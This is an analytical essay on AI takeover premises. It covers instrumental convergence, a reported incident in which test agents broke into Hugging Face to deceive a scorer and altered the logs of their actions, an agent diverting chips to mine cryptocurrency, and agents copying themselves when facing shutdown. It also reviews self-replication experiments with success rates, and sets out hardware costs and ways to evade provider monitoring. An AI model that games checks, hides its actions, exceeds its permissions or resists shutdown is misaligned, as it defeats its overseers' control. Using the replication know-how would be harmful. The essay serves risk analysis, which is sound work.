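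Pursuing a harmful goal also takes much more consistency than giving harmful answers. If a plan needs 20 malicious decisions in a row, and the model makes each one with an independent probability of one in five, it would make all 20 about once in 10¹⁴ attempts. Real decisions are not independent, since a model that has written down a malicious plan may well continue with it. But these experiments mainly measured answers to questions, so they don't show that a model that gives harmful answers a fifth of the time would work towards a goal for a week. Instilling a persistent harmful goal would probably take longer training on long tasks, as instilling a persistent helpful one does.

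### Harm as a means to a harmless goal

A system can also do harm that nobody asked for, if the harm is a useful step towards something else. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, described tendencies that he expected in any sufficiently advanced AI system unless its designers counteracted them. His best-known example is a chess-playing robot. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, warned that a carelessly designed one would resist being switched off, break into other machines to copy itself and try to steal resources. The part of his argument that concerns resources has three premises:

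1. The system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal.
2. For almost any goal, having more space, time, energy and matter helps.
3. The goal gives no weight to the people who would be hurt when the system takes them.

Bostrom generalised this as the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, including survival and resources. He thought more intelligent agents were more likely to recognise these intermediate goals. He also noted that acquiring more resources may not be worth the effort for an agent that has no easy way to get them or that competes with others as powerful as itself, and these conditions matter for present systems.

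Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that power would help an agent reach its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system may also have several goals. The argument for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and Thorstad finds no good argument for that.

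Formal work has given the thesis qualified support. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that rational agents with randomly selected desires would be biased towards certain choices, such as those that preserve their desires or leave less to chance. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds at least some truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, but doubts that it predicts much, because it is often impossible to rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants. The idea predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

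These objections are about what a planner would choose, not how much compute it needs to choose. A planner that compares possible actions already uses compute to do so, and theft is one more action to compare. Two recent incidents give some evidence of how systems choose in practice.

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, an agent that a team linked to the Chinese technology company Alibaba trained on software tasks in isolated environments. During training, the company's firewall flagged traffic from the training servers. The team traced this to the agent, which had opened a connection to an outside machine and diverted some of the servers' chips to mining cryptocurrency. Its tasks included no instructions to do this, and the team interpreted the behaviour as a side effect of reinforcement learning with tools.

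The case fits Omohundro's prediction in that an agent with a harmless task took computing power for another use. It is less clear that the mining was a means to anything. Cryptocurrency does not help a program pass a coding test, and an agent that tries many actions during training may take some that serve no goal.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The evidence from July 2026 is much fuller. Agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, meant to be isolated from one another, had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message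 board. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

The agents' assigned goal was to pass ExploitGym, a test in which each had to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and the agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Within hours they could produce the data without exploiting the flaw. But they assumed the automated scorer would also check how they had obtained it, so they looked for ways to deceive the scorer.

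METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. In July, Fortune (2026) had instead reported that the agents were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented the check the agents were trying to get around, so they could have passed with the data they already had.

METR's finding on motive is tentative because the investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable, to read about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. The datasets also missed a small part of the activity. Still, the incident is unlikely to be isolated, since The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of other incidents of agent misbehaviour across all the major AI companies.

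The harmful plan required no separate training run, but hundreds of agents worked to carry it out. Suppose that 700 agents each wrote 5 million tokens in a day, as in the earlier examples, on a model with 30 billion active parameters. They would use about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, equivalent to one H100 running at full speed for two and a half days. The real figure may be many times higher, because reading also takes compute and OpenAI's models, whose size is not public, may be larger.

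Some of this work was needed only because the plan was illicit. The agents did extensive research on altering the records of their own actions, and METR found such alterations, all small, in roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. The claim that planning a theft takes much the same computation as planning a delivery therefore slightly understates what a theft needs, because a thief, unlike a delivery company, also has to avoid detection and get past people's defences. The extra compute depends on how good the defences are, and there is no general estimate of it.

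METR found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside the scope of their tasks, so a model that can state the right rule may still break it. This weakens one of Thorstad's arguments. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused for sensible moral reasons, which he takes as evidence that language models understand a badly specified goal well enough not to pursue it at all costs. The incident doesn't undermine his larger point, since the agents wanted a passing score and didn't try to disempower anyone.

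### Whether the agents were "rogue"

News coverage often called the agents rogue. People who object to the word point out that the agents were trying to complete their assigned test. OpenAI said in its early statements that the models had no malicious intent. Fortune quoted Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who worked on the company's technical account, saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Fortune also suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating.

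That last suggestion is hard to reconcile with METR's evidence that agents worked on concealing what they had done. OpenAI's own description also became more critical, with *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describing the actions as misaligned with the goals of the assigned tasks. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier, and that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security. If so, training may have already made cheating a habit, so that an agent no longer had to discover it as a means.

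"Rogue" fairly describes the agents' conduct, since they knowingly went beyond their instructions and worked together to do it, but the word is misleading if it suggests that they had adopted a purpose of their own. They were also running under reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* maintains that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the attack, so the incident is weak evidence of how often released models would get this far.

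### Keeping to a goal

Causing serious harm usually takes longer than giving a single answer. Omohundro and Bostrom expected advanced systems to protect their goals from change, because an agent is more likely to achieve a goal that it keeps.

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues, however, that an agent can be rational about means without preserving its goals. If that is right, intelligence alone does not ensure that a system will keep the same goals, and researchers have to measure whether it does.

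Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured something close to it. They gave models the same task many times, usually at least 30, and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of a model's error that stays the same from one attempt to the next, as when it always picks the same wrong answer. Variance is the part that changes between attempts. The paper defines incoherence as variance divided by total error, so it is 0 if every mistake is consistent and 1 if the mistakes have no consistent direction. A system that steadily pursued the wrong goal would have high bias and low incoherence.

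The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the open-weight Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. In all these settings, the models' errors or answers became less consistent as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Long tasks tend to be harder, which could explain the pattern by itself, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Longer attempts were much less consistent than shorter ones, even though their average accuracy was similar.

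Larger models were more coherent on easy questions. On the hardest ones, they were equally or less coherent than smaller models, though that trend was noisy. The researchers also trained models of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Small models eventually strayed from the program's path and stopped making progress. Larger models got closer to the lowest point, but increasing their size reduced bias faster than variance. The researchers take this to mean that models learn the right objective faster than they learn to act on it consistently over many steps.

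A more capable model can be more incoherent without being worse at keeping to a goal, because incoherence is variance as a share of total error. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.20, while a large one has 0.05 and 0.10. The large model's incoherence is 67 per cent and the small model's is 40 per cent, but the large model makes half as much random error and less than a third as much error overall. METR's results also suggest that more capable models are no worse at keeping to a goal, because a model cannot complete a 12-hour task if it keeps losing track of the task.

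Hägele and colleagues also tested models on tasks that had a known right answer and, in their view, no serious flaw in what training rewarded. They write that if training did reward the wrong thing, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve. The Hugging Face agents, hundreds of which worked towards the same unwanted end for days, may be an example.

Developers can make a model somewhat more consistent by using more compute when it runs. When Hägele and colleagues averaged *E* separate answers from o4-mini, the variance fell in proportion to 1/*E*, so halving it took twice as much computation. This works for exam questions, but an agent that has sent an email or moved money usually can't go back and average over other attempts. Written notes can preserve the wording of a goal with almost no extra compute. ROME's software keeps a to-do file that the agent can reread and update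 between sessions, and the Hugging Face agents used their message board to assign work and avoid duplicating it. But notes don't ensure that an agent chooses sensible actions in pursuit of its goal, and the models with short horizons fail mostly because they choose poor actions.

In the rough relation derived earlier from METR's data, the time horizon grows as effective compute to the power of 0.88, so completing tasks ten times as long takes about 14 times as much effective compute. The relation comes from ordinary software tasks, but there is no evident reason for it to differ much for harmful ones. A system that could run a fraud for a month would need roughly the same ability as one that could run an honest business for a month, plus the ability to avoid being caught.

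## The hardware needed to run one capable agent

By the brain estimates, a single data-centre chip may have enough arithmetic speed to satisfy premise 2. But the language models that run today's agents are usually limited by memory and bandwidth.

### One agent on one chip

Qwen3.6-27B is the smallest model that Air and colleagues ran in their tests, and they ran it on one A100. In the usual 16-bit format, each of its 27 billion parameters takes up 2 bytes, so the model fills 54 of the chip's 80 gigabytes. The A100 can read about 2 terabytes (2 × 10¹² bytes) from its memory per second. It has to read all 54 gigabytes to write one token, so for a single user it can write at most

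(2 × 10¹²) / (54 × 10⁹) ≈ 37 tokens per second.

By the 2-FLOP rule, each token takes 5.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, so 37 tokens per second take about 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s. Nvidia rates the A100 at about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, so the agent uses less than 1 per cent of the chip's arithmetic capacity.

At 37 tokens per second, the agent could write 3.2 million tokens a day, nearly two thirds of what Bollinger and colleagues expect from a highly active agent. Reading is much faster because the chip can process many tokens of a document in each pass through the weights. At 40 per cent of its rated speed, the A100 would read about 2,300 tokens per second.

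The agent's 2 × 10¹² FLOP/s is about a five-hundredth of Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. The agent's figure mostly reflects how fast one chip can read its memory. On a chip with twice the bandwidth, the same model would perform twice as many FLOP/s without planning any better. Carlsmith's estimate covers everything a brain does, including seeing and controlling a body, and Qwen can do only part of that. The ratio therefore does not show that Qwen does a person's work with a five-hundredth of the computation, or that it has a five-hundredth of a person's ability.

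A model's ability depends heavily on its training, which a count of FLOP/s doesn't measure. Air and colleagues tested two Qwen models, each with 35 billion parameters, on the same type of chip. The older model failed to install a working copy of itself in all 25 attempts, while its successor succeeded in 4 of 31.

### Sharing the chip

Most of the A100's arithmetic units sit idle when it serves one agent. A company avoids this waste by batching, which means running many copies of the model at once so that each read of the weights produces a token for every copy. Reiner Pope, who heads the chip start-up MatX, explained the economics in a lecture for the Dwarkesh Podcast. In a slightly adapted form, the time for *B* copies to write one token each is at least the larger of these two:

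- arithmetic time = 2 × *B* × active parameters / chip speed
- memory time = (size of the weights + *B* × size of one cache) / bandwidth

The cache stores the model's intermediate results for the text so far, so the model does not have to recompute them for every new token. Each copy needs its own cache, which grows with the length of the agent's records.

On the A100, the weights leave 26 gigabytes free. If each copy's cache takes up 1 gigabyte, 26 copies fit. The chip then reads 80 gigabytes per step and completes 25 steps per second. Each copy writes 25 tokens per second instead of 37, but together they write 650, almost 18 times as many as the single agent.

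Air and colleagues put the rental price of an A100 at $1 to $2 an hour. At that price, a million tokens of output cost $7.50 to $15 if one agent uses the chip alone, and 43 to 85 cents if 26 agents share it. Pope says that without this sharing, called batching, the cost can be a thousand times higher on large systems. Some companies sell a fast mode that delivers tokens 2.5 times as quickly for 6 times the price. Pope attributes this trade-off mainly to smaller batches.

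Batching lowers the cost per agent for anyone who runs many agents, including criminals, because renting a chip costs the same whether it runs one agent or 26.

### Fitting a model onto a gaming card

Quantisation means storing each parameter in fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a 4-bit number only 16, so the program rounds each parameter to the nearest available value. It usually stores a scale factor for each small group of parameters, which lets the 16 values cover that group's range. Rounding does little harm at 8 bits, but the errors grow as the number of bits falls.

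At 4 bits, the 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 13.5 gigabytes, plus a little for the scale factors. It fits on an RTX 5090, a gaming card with 32 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of about 1.8 terabytes per second. Because the card has less data to read for each token, it could write up to about 130 tokens per second, more than three times as many as the A100 running the uncompressed model.

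Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that one such card, costing under $2,500, could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. It compared small open-weight models with leading ones on two sets of exam questions, on a combined index and on a ranking based on users' preferences. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 52 on the combined index in December 2024, and Qwen3 30B-A3B, which fits on the card when compressed, scored 53 less than eight months later. But Qwen3 scored slightly lower than o1 on a set of graduate-level science questions, with 71 per cent against 75.

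Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer. Its data end in August 2025. The tests mostly measure single answers rather than long tasks, so the lag can't be converted directly into a time horizon.

Evidence from 2026 is less direct. On Epoch AI's general index of ability, the best open-weight models of any size have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, but the largest open-weight models are far too big to run on a gaming card. In Air and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.6-27B installed a working copy of itself in 33 per cent of the runs in which it did not refuse. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released two months before the paper appeared, had the same success rate, though Claude Opus 4.6 did far better than either.

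Air and colleagues argue that this brings self-replication within reach of consumer hardware, because the model is small enough for an RTX 5090. That is plausible, but they measured the 33 per cent on an A100. Compressing the model might lower that figure, because small losses of accuracy at each step can add up over a long task. The agent's cache also has to share the card's memory with the weights.

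### A large open-weight model

The Chinese company Z.ai released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in June 2026. Z.ai lists this family of models at 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for each token. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, reports that the published files contain 753 billion parameters.

The gap between total and active parameters comes from a design called mixture of experts. In place of the usual single block of weights, 75 of the model's 78 layers have 256 smaller blocks, called experts, and one more that every token uses. For each token, a small router network picks 8 of the 256 experts. The other 248 aren't used for that token, but they must stay in memory because the next token may use them. GLM-5.2 therefore needs about as much arithmetic per token as an ordinary model with 40 billion parameters, but almost 19 times as much memory.

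| Bits per parameter | Memory for 744 billion parameters | Hardware that holds it |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,488 GB | More than one eight-chip server |
| 8 | 744 GB | Eight H200s, with 1,128 GB in total |
| 4 | 372 GB, or about 465 GB in Nvidia's version | Eight A100s, with 640 GB in total |

Nvidia compresses only the experts to 4 bits, so its version is larger than the simple calculation suggests. vLLM's *GLM-5.2*, a guide to running the model with the open-source program vLLM, treats the 8-bit version as the practical default. The H200, a successor to the H100, has 141 gigabytes of memory. *How to Run GLM-5.2 Locally with Unsloth*, from the chip-rental company Thunder Compute, recommends eight A100s for a 4-bit version.

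The same server can be built with H20s, chips that Nvidia designed for China under American export limits. The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed, yet the vLLM project reports that eight of them generate more than 70 tokens per second for a single user. The setup uses speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them in a single pass. Not counting rejected predictions, generating 70 tokens takes about 5.6 × 10¹² FLOP, less than 1 per cent of what the eight chips can perform in a second.

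Eight H20s, each with a memory bandwidth of roughly 4 terabytes per second, could read the 40 gigabytes of active parameters about 800 times per second. The actual speed is less than a tenth of that, partly because the chips have to exchange results at every layer. For a model spread over several chips, the bandwidth calculation gives an upper limit, and a real system may be much slower.

Long records limit how many agents a server can hold. A server with eight of AMD's MI325X chips, running vLLM, had room for a cache of about 1.56 million tokens. That is enough for three agents with records of 500,000 tokens each, or 31 agents with records of 50,000.

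### What the large model costs and can do

Nvidia does not publish a price for a server with eight H200s, but $300,000 to $400,000 is a reasonable guess. Air and colleagues put the rental price of two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour. At that rate, eight would cost $20 to $32 an hour, or $175,000 to $280,000 a year, and H200s probably cost somewhat more. The 4-bit version is cheaper to run. Eight A100s at $1 to $2 an hour each cost $8 to $16 an hour, which many people could afford for a weekend but few for a year.

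A desktop computer can also run the model, more cheaply but more slowly. Unsloth, a company that publishes compressed models, ran a version labelled 1-bit on a Mac Studio with 256 gigabytes of memory, a machine that costs several thousand dollars. The model generated about 21.6 tokens per second, or up to 1.9 million a day. However, Unsloth's demonstration compared only single answers to one prompt, which is weak evidence that such heavy compression preserves the ability to complete long tasks.

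In Z.ai's own results, which Unsloth's *GLM-5.2-GGUF* reproduces, the uncompressed GLM-5.2 scored close to the leading closed models of its time on some programming tests. On SWE-bench Pro, which consists of real software problems, it scored 62.1, against 69.2 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 58.6 for GPT-5.5. On SWE-Marathon, a test of much longer programming work, it scored 13, against 26 for Opus 4.8 and 12 for GPT-5.5. Its gap with the best closed model therefore seems wider on the long tasks that matter most here.

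Better training can narrow that gap without new hardware. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and vLLM's *GLM-5.3* confirms that it fits the same server. According to SemiAnalysis, Z.ai kept the underlying model and changed only the later stages of training. Z.ai reports that on ExploitGym, the hacking test from the Hugging Face incident, the number of tasks the model completes within two hours rose from 29 to 105. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* independently ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cyber ability, six to seven months behind the closed ones.

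### Renting the model instead of the machine

An owner with only a laptop can instead pay a company to run the model. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* lists the price of using GLM-5.2 this way as $4.40 per million tokens written and $1.40 per million read. Text that the service has already processed and cached costs 26 cents per million tokens.

Writing 5 million tokens a day would cost an agent $22. Rereading 100 million tokens of its own records, nearly all from the cache, would add about $26. The daily total is roughly $50, compared with $480 to $770 a day to rent a server with eight H100-class chips.

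The service is cheaper because it batches requests from many customers. At 70 tokens per second, a person who rented a whole server for one agent would pay between about $80 and $130 per million tokens written. The mixture-of-experts design makes sharing especially valuable, because different tokens use different experts. If experts were chosen at random, 100 copies writing at once would use about 96 per cent of the experts in each layer, so the chips would have to read almost the whole model at every step. Only a very large batch keeps the amount of reading per token low, and few individuals have enough agents to fill one.

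An agent that rents its model is also very easy to move. OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program, defines each agent by a few text files, totaling about 50 kilobytes, that contain its instructions, character and notes. Anyone can download the program itself. The Qwen model with 122 billion parameters that Air and colleagues' agents copied takes up about 119 gigabytes, over 2 million times as much as the text files. At 100 megabits per second, sending the model would take more than two and a half hours, while sending the text files would take a few thousandths of a second.

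This arrangement leaves the agent vulnerable because the provider can refuse its requests, watch its traffic or close its account. Bollinger and colleagues call this the "inference chokepoint". They argue that the most capable agents have to send every step of their reasoning through a few cloud providers, and that monitoring traffic to those providers is the most reliable way to detect an agent that has escaped control. Their argument is strongest for closed models, which only a few companies can serve. But any company with a suitable server can offer GLM-5.2, so an agent cut off by one provider could move to another, or its owner could run the model privately. Bollinger and colleagues acknowledge that agents running entirely on local machines leave fewer traces for outsiders to find.

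### What a laboratory and an individual can run

Developers keep the sizes of the leading closed models secret, but even a model ten times the size of GLM-5.2, which is a generous guess, would fit on seven servers costing perhaps $2 million to $3 million. Its weights would take up 7.4 terabytes at 8 bits each and need 53 H200s. The 29,000 H100s in the earlier example of a large training run have enough memory to hold about 300 copies of those weights. Each copy could serve many agents at once if the developer left enough memory free for their caches.

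A laboratory can therefore run thousands of the most capable agents that exist. Those agents have time horizons of at least 16 hours on software tasks, but no comparable record on open-ended plans. If dangerous planning needs a much larger model than today's, a laboratory probably has the hardware to run that model too.

An individual's choices are narrower, and the most capable ones depend on somebody else's machines:

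| Arrangement | Cost | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| One RTX 5090 | Under $2,500 for the card | On exam-style tests in 2025, about that of the best models 6 to 12 months earlier |
| One rented A100 | $1 to $2 an hour | Qwen3.6-27B, which copied itself to an easy target in 33 per cent of runs |
| Eight rented A100s | $8 to $16 an hour | GLM-5.2 at 4 bits, with some loss of accuracy |
| A laptop and paid access | About $50 a day for GLM-5.2 | That of the best models on sale, for as long as the provider allows |

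A person of ordinary means can afford to buy the hardware for an agent that writes code, uses tools and breaks into poorly defended machines. Renting a much better agent costs about $50 a day, or $18,000 a year. Running a model as large as GLM-5.2 privately at full quality still requires the budget of a small company. For an individual, premise 2 holds if a model like Qwen3.6-27B is capable enough to be dangerous, but it is much less secure if dangerous planning requires the abilities of the best closed models.

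## Experiments on agents obtaining machines and copying themselves

In every arrangement priced so far, a person buys or rents the hardware. Premise 5 is that the system could get machines for itself and keep them. Since 2024 several groups have tested parts of this premise, usually by telling an agent to put a working copy of itself on another machine. The agents' success rates range from 0 to 90 per cent, and much of the variation comes from how much of the work the researchers did in advance.

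Self-replication involves more steps than most of the tests cover. According to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, researchers at Anthropic divide it into five. The model finds a target, gains the right to run programs on it, transfers its weights and supporting software, starts the copy, and tries to repeat the process from the new machine.

### Copying to a machine that is already open

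Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran some of the first tests. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) claimed that two systems built on open-weight models could already copy themselves without human help. BGR's *AI can now replicate itself* reports that a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta succeeded in five of ten trials and a 72-billion-parameter model from Alibaba succeeded in nine of ten. BGR also points out that the models were following instructions, so the trials tested whether they could copy themselves, not whether they were inclined to.

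The Fudan group then extended the test to 32 systems in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025). They put each model in a loop with access to a command line and told it to replicate itself, without explaining how. A trial counted as a success only if both the model and its agent program were running on the target and answering requests independently of the original. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded. The smallest of these used a model with 14 billion parameters, which can run on a personal computer.

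The target was a container, an isolated compartment that behaves like a separate computer, on a laboratory server. The agents already had access to it and did not have to find or break into a machine, so the test mainly covered two of the five steps, the transfer and the start-up. These steps still took some planning. The researchers had installed only basic software on the target, so the agents had to find out what was missing and install it, and some agents shut down other programs that interfered with their work.

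Pan and colleagues report that the success rate rose from 10 per cent at 14 billion parameters to 70 per cent at 123 billion. These rates are imprecise because each model had only ten trials. The results are compatible with a true rate of about 2 to 40 per cent for the smaller model and about 40 to 89 per cent for the larger. Size also doesn't fully predict success, since Air and colleagues cite a 32-billion-parameter model from the same study that also reached 70 per cent. General ability seems to matter more. Pan and colleagues saw no successes among models that scored 39 or less on LiveBench, a broad public test.

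They also set up a scenario in which an agent working on an unrelated task came across signs that people meant to shut it down. In some trials the agent copied itself without being told to, which is the kind of behaviour Omohundro predicted. This result is weak evidence of how often agents would copy themselves outside a scenario designed to elicit it.

OpenAI and Google had tested their own models on parts of self-replication and concluded that the risk was minimal. Pan and colleagues think their results differed partly because of their agent program, which made the model write down what it understood, what it lacked and its next three steps before each action. Another likely reason is that copying to an open machine is easier than some of the companies' tests.

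### Testing the parts separately

The AI Security Institute, or AISI, a British government body, took the job apart. Its benchmark, which Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, in *RepliBench* (2025), describe, covers four abilities:

- **Obtaining resources**, such as an account with a company that rents out computers.
- **Exfiltrating weights**, or getting a copy of the model out of the place where its owner keeps it.
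- **Replicating onto compute**, or installing a working copy on the new machine.
- **Persistence**, or keeping access to the machine over time.

AISI tested seven leading models. They did consistently well at obtaining compute, such as navigating a rental company's website, but struggled to install copies and keep their access. In one of the harder tasks, Recursive Replication, an agent had to spread copies across a network, and AISI then checked whether a copy could do the same. No model could perform every component.

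Air and colleagues report that the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, passed 15 of 20 groups of tasks. The standard for passing was lenient, since the model only needed a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, which reaches one half when *p* is about 6.7 per cent. Allowing ten attempts is fair for a task such as opening an account, which an agent can retry for days, but less fair for a theft that alerts the owner when it fails.

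An agent that can do each part of the task may also fail at the whole. If an agent succeeded in each of the four areas half the time, and the results were independent, it would succeed in all four in only about one attempt in 16. AISI does not claim that success on every component would guarantee success at the whole task.

In its later *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI tracks simplified self-replication as one of three areas of autonomy. It found that models completed hour-long software tasks more than 40 per cent of the time, up from less than 5 per cent in late 2023. This measures general skill, but installing a model on an unfamiliar machine is largely a software task, so of the RepliBench areas where models were weak, it will probably improve fastest.

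### Breaking in first

Experiments by Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, support this. The researchers gave their agents one prompt telling them to break into a particular server, obtain its login details and install a complete working model there. The agents then worked without human help. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

Each target had a single flaw that was common and easy to exploit, and no additional defences. The agent did not have to find the target among other machines, and the target had chips capable of running the model. In most runs, attacker and target were two containers on one server, so the transfer did not cross the internet. But unlike the Fudan tests, this test included the break-in.

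| Model | Success when it did not refuse | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 (81%) | 73% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

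The rise from 6 to 81 per cent within nine months is far too large to be chance. The tie between GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B does not show that they are equally capable, because their tasks and setups differed. Each Qwen model copied itself, while the closed models installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which takes up more memory and needs two chips. The open-weight models also used different agent programs and could hand the copying to a second agent with a fresh context.

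Refusals greatly change some of the figures. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 77 times out of 124. Since the owner of an open-weight model can cheaply train it not to refuse, the rate excluding refusals is a better guide to what a malicious owner could achieve.

On these targets, the agents mostly failed at work that a system administrator would consider routine, rather than at the break-in. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained full control of the target in 64 per cent of the runs in which it did not refuse, but the second agent found the model files it was supposed to copy in only 26 per cent. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B gained control in 81 per cent and produced a working copy in 13 per cent. Better defences would make the break-in harder.

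A copy that cannot make further copies is of limited use to a system trying to spread, so Air and colleagues saved the machines on which Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had succeeded and had the new copies attack a second target, then a third. They succeeded in 9 per cent of attempts on the second target and 6 per cent on the third. Combined with the 19 per cent rate for the first target, this gives 0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06, or about one complete chain in a thousand, if each copy gets a single attempt. A real replicator could retry many times, unless its failures attracted attention.

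The researchers also tested a chain of copies on rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first machine. It copied itself to the second, and successive copies reached the third and fourth within 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy, before the researchers stopped the process. This shows that the process can work between continents, but one run is not enough to estimate a success rate. Each machine also had a data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory and the address of the next target. Very few computers have such a chip, and those that do are probably better protected than the machines in this test.

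In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, who works on AI adoption at a business school, calls the system "a worm with a planner attached". A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. He was countering talk of machine consciousness, and he is right that the experiment has nothing to do with it. But a planner that can spread like a worm is close to the system premise 5 describes, so his description is only partly reassuring.

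Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes another worm of this kind, a prototype from the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and ServiceNow. It breaks into computers and uses their graphics chips to run the model that plans the next attack. Centrum.cz mentions a worm from a June 2026 paper, apparently the same one, that worked out its approach for each machine as it went. The researchers kept it on an isolated network and withheld some details to prevent misuse. Like Palisade's agents, it depends on finding machines with suitable chips.

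### Fifteen television boxes

William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team studied machines without such chips. Anthropic published their study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, on 12 October 2026. Each of its several experiments tested a different part of self-replication.

In one experiment, the researchers ran Google's open-weight model Gemma4-26B-A4B on 15 off-brand Android TV boxes, small devices that connect a television to the internet. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports that each box cost about $55, or $825 for all 15, and had 4 gigabytes of memory. The model was too large for one box. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) reports that each box held two of its layers.

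Together, the 15 boxes generated 0.39 tokens per second, or one token every 2.6 seconds. Each token has to pass through all the layers in order, so the boxes work one after another. Each box takes about a sixth of a second on average to do its share and send on the result. The boxes were all on one local network. Boxes in different homes would have to exchange results over the internet, which would probably be slower.

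At this speed the model can write

0.39 × 86,400 ≈ 34,000 tokens per day.

A task that needs a million tokens would take a month. The 5 million tokens that Bollinger and colleagues expect from a highly active agent in one day would take about five months. The single A100 in the earlier example generates 37 tokens per second, nearly a hundred times as fast.

The boxes do very little arithmetic. Gemma's name indicates about 4 billion active parameters, so by the 2-FLOP rule it uses about 3 × 10⁹ FLOP/s at this speed. That is three millionths of what one H100 can do, and about three times Moravec's figure for a retina. A language model that can plan in words can evidently run on very little compute if slow output is acceptable. A fraud conducted by email might still work with replies that take hours, but an agent that has to react to a defender within minutes could not work at this speed.

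### Setting up on unfamiliar hardware

Another experiment tested whether a small model could get an AI model running on hardware it had not seen before. Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion parameters, succeeded on eight of nine types, including Apple computers, a PC with an RTX 4090, a small Nvidia computer for hobbyists and robots, and one of Google's AI chips. *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026) reports that Qwen installed Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rather than a copy of itself, and that the researchers did not test whether it could break into the machines because earlier work had shown that small models could do so.

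The researchers also let each generation of agents leave notes for the next on what had worked. According to Centrum.cz, agents succeeded 45 per cent of the time without inherited notes and 61 to 84 per cent of the time with them. The model weights did not change, so the improvement required no training, only the compute needed to read the notes. Testing one fresh agent may therefore underestimate how good a population of weak agents can become at this task.

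Speed was again the problem. Anthropic estimated that, at the speed of the TV boxes, Qwen3.5-9B would take 28 to 51 hours to set up a model and Gemma would take 71 to 150 hours. If Gemma spent all that time writing at 0.39 tokens per second, the job would require 100,000 to 210,000 tokens. An RTX 5090 would generate that many tokens in 13 to 27 minutes at 130 tokens per second, the speed estimated earlier for a compressed 27-billion-parameter model, so the delay of several days comes from the slow boxes rather than the task.

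### The complete sequence

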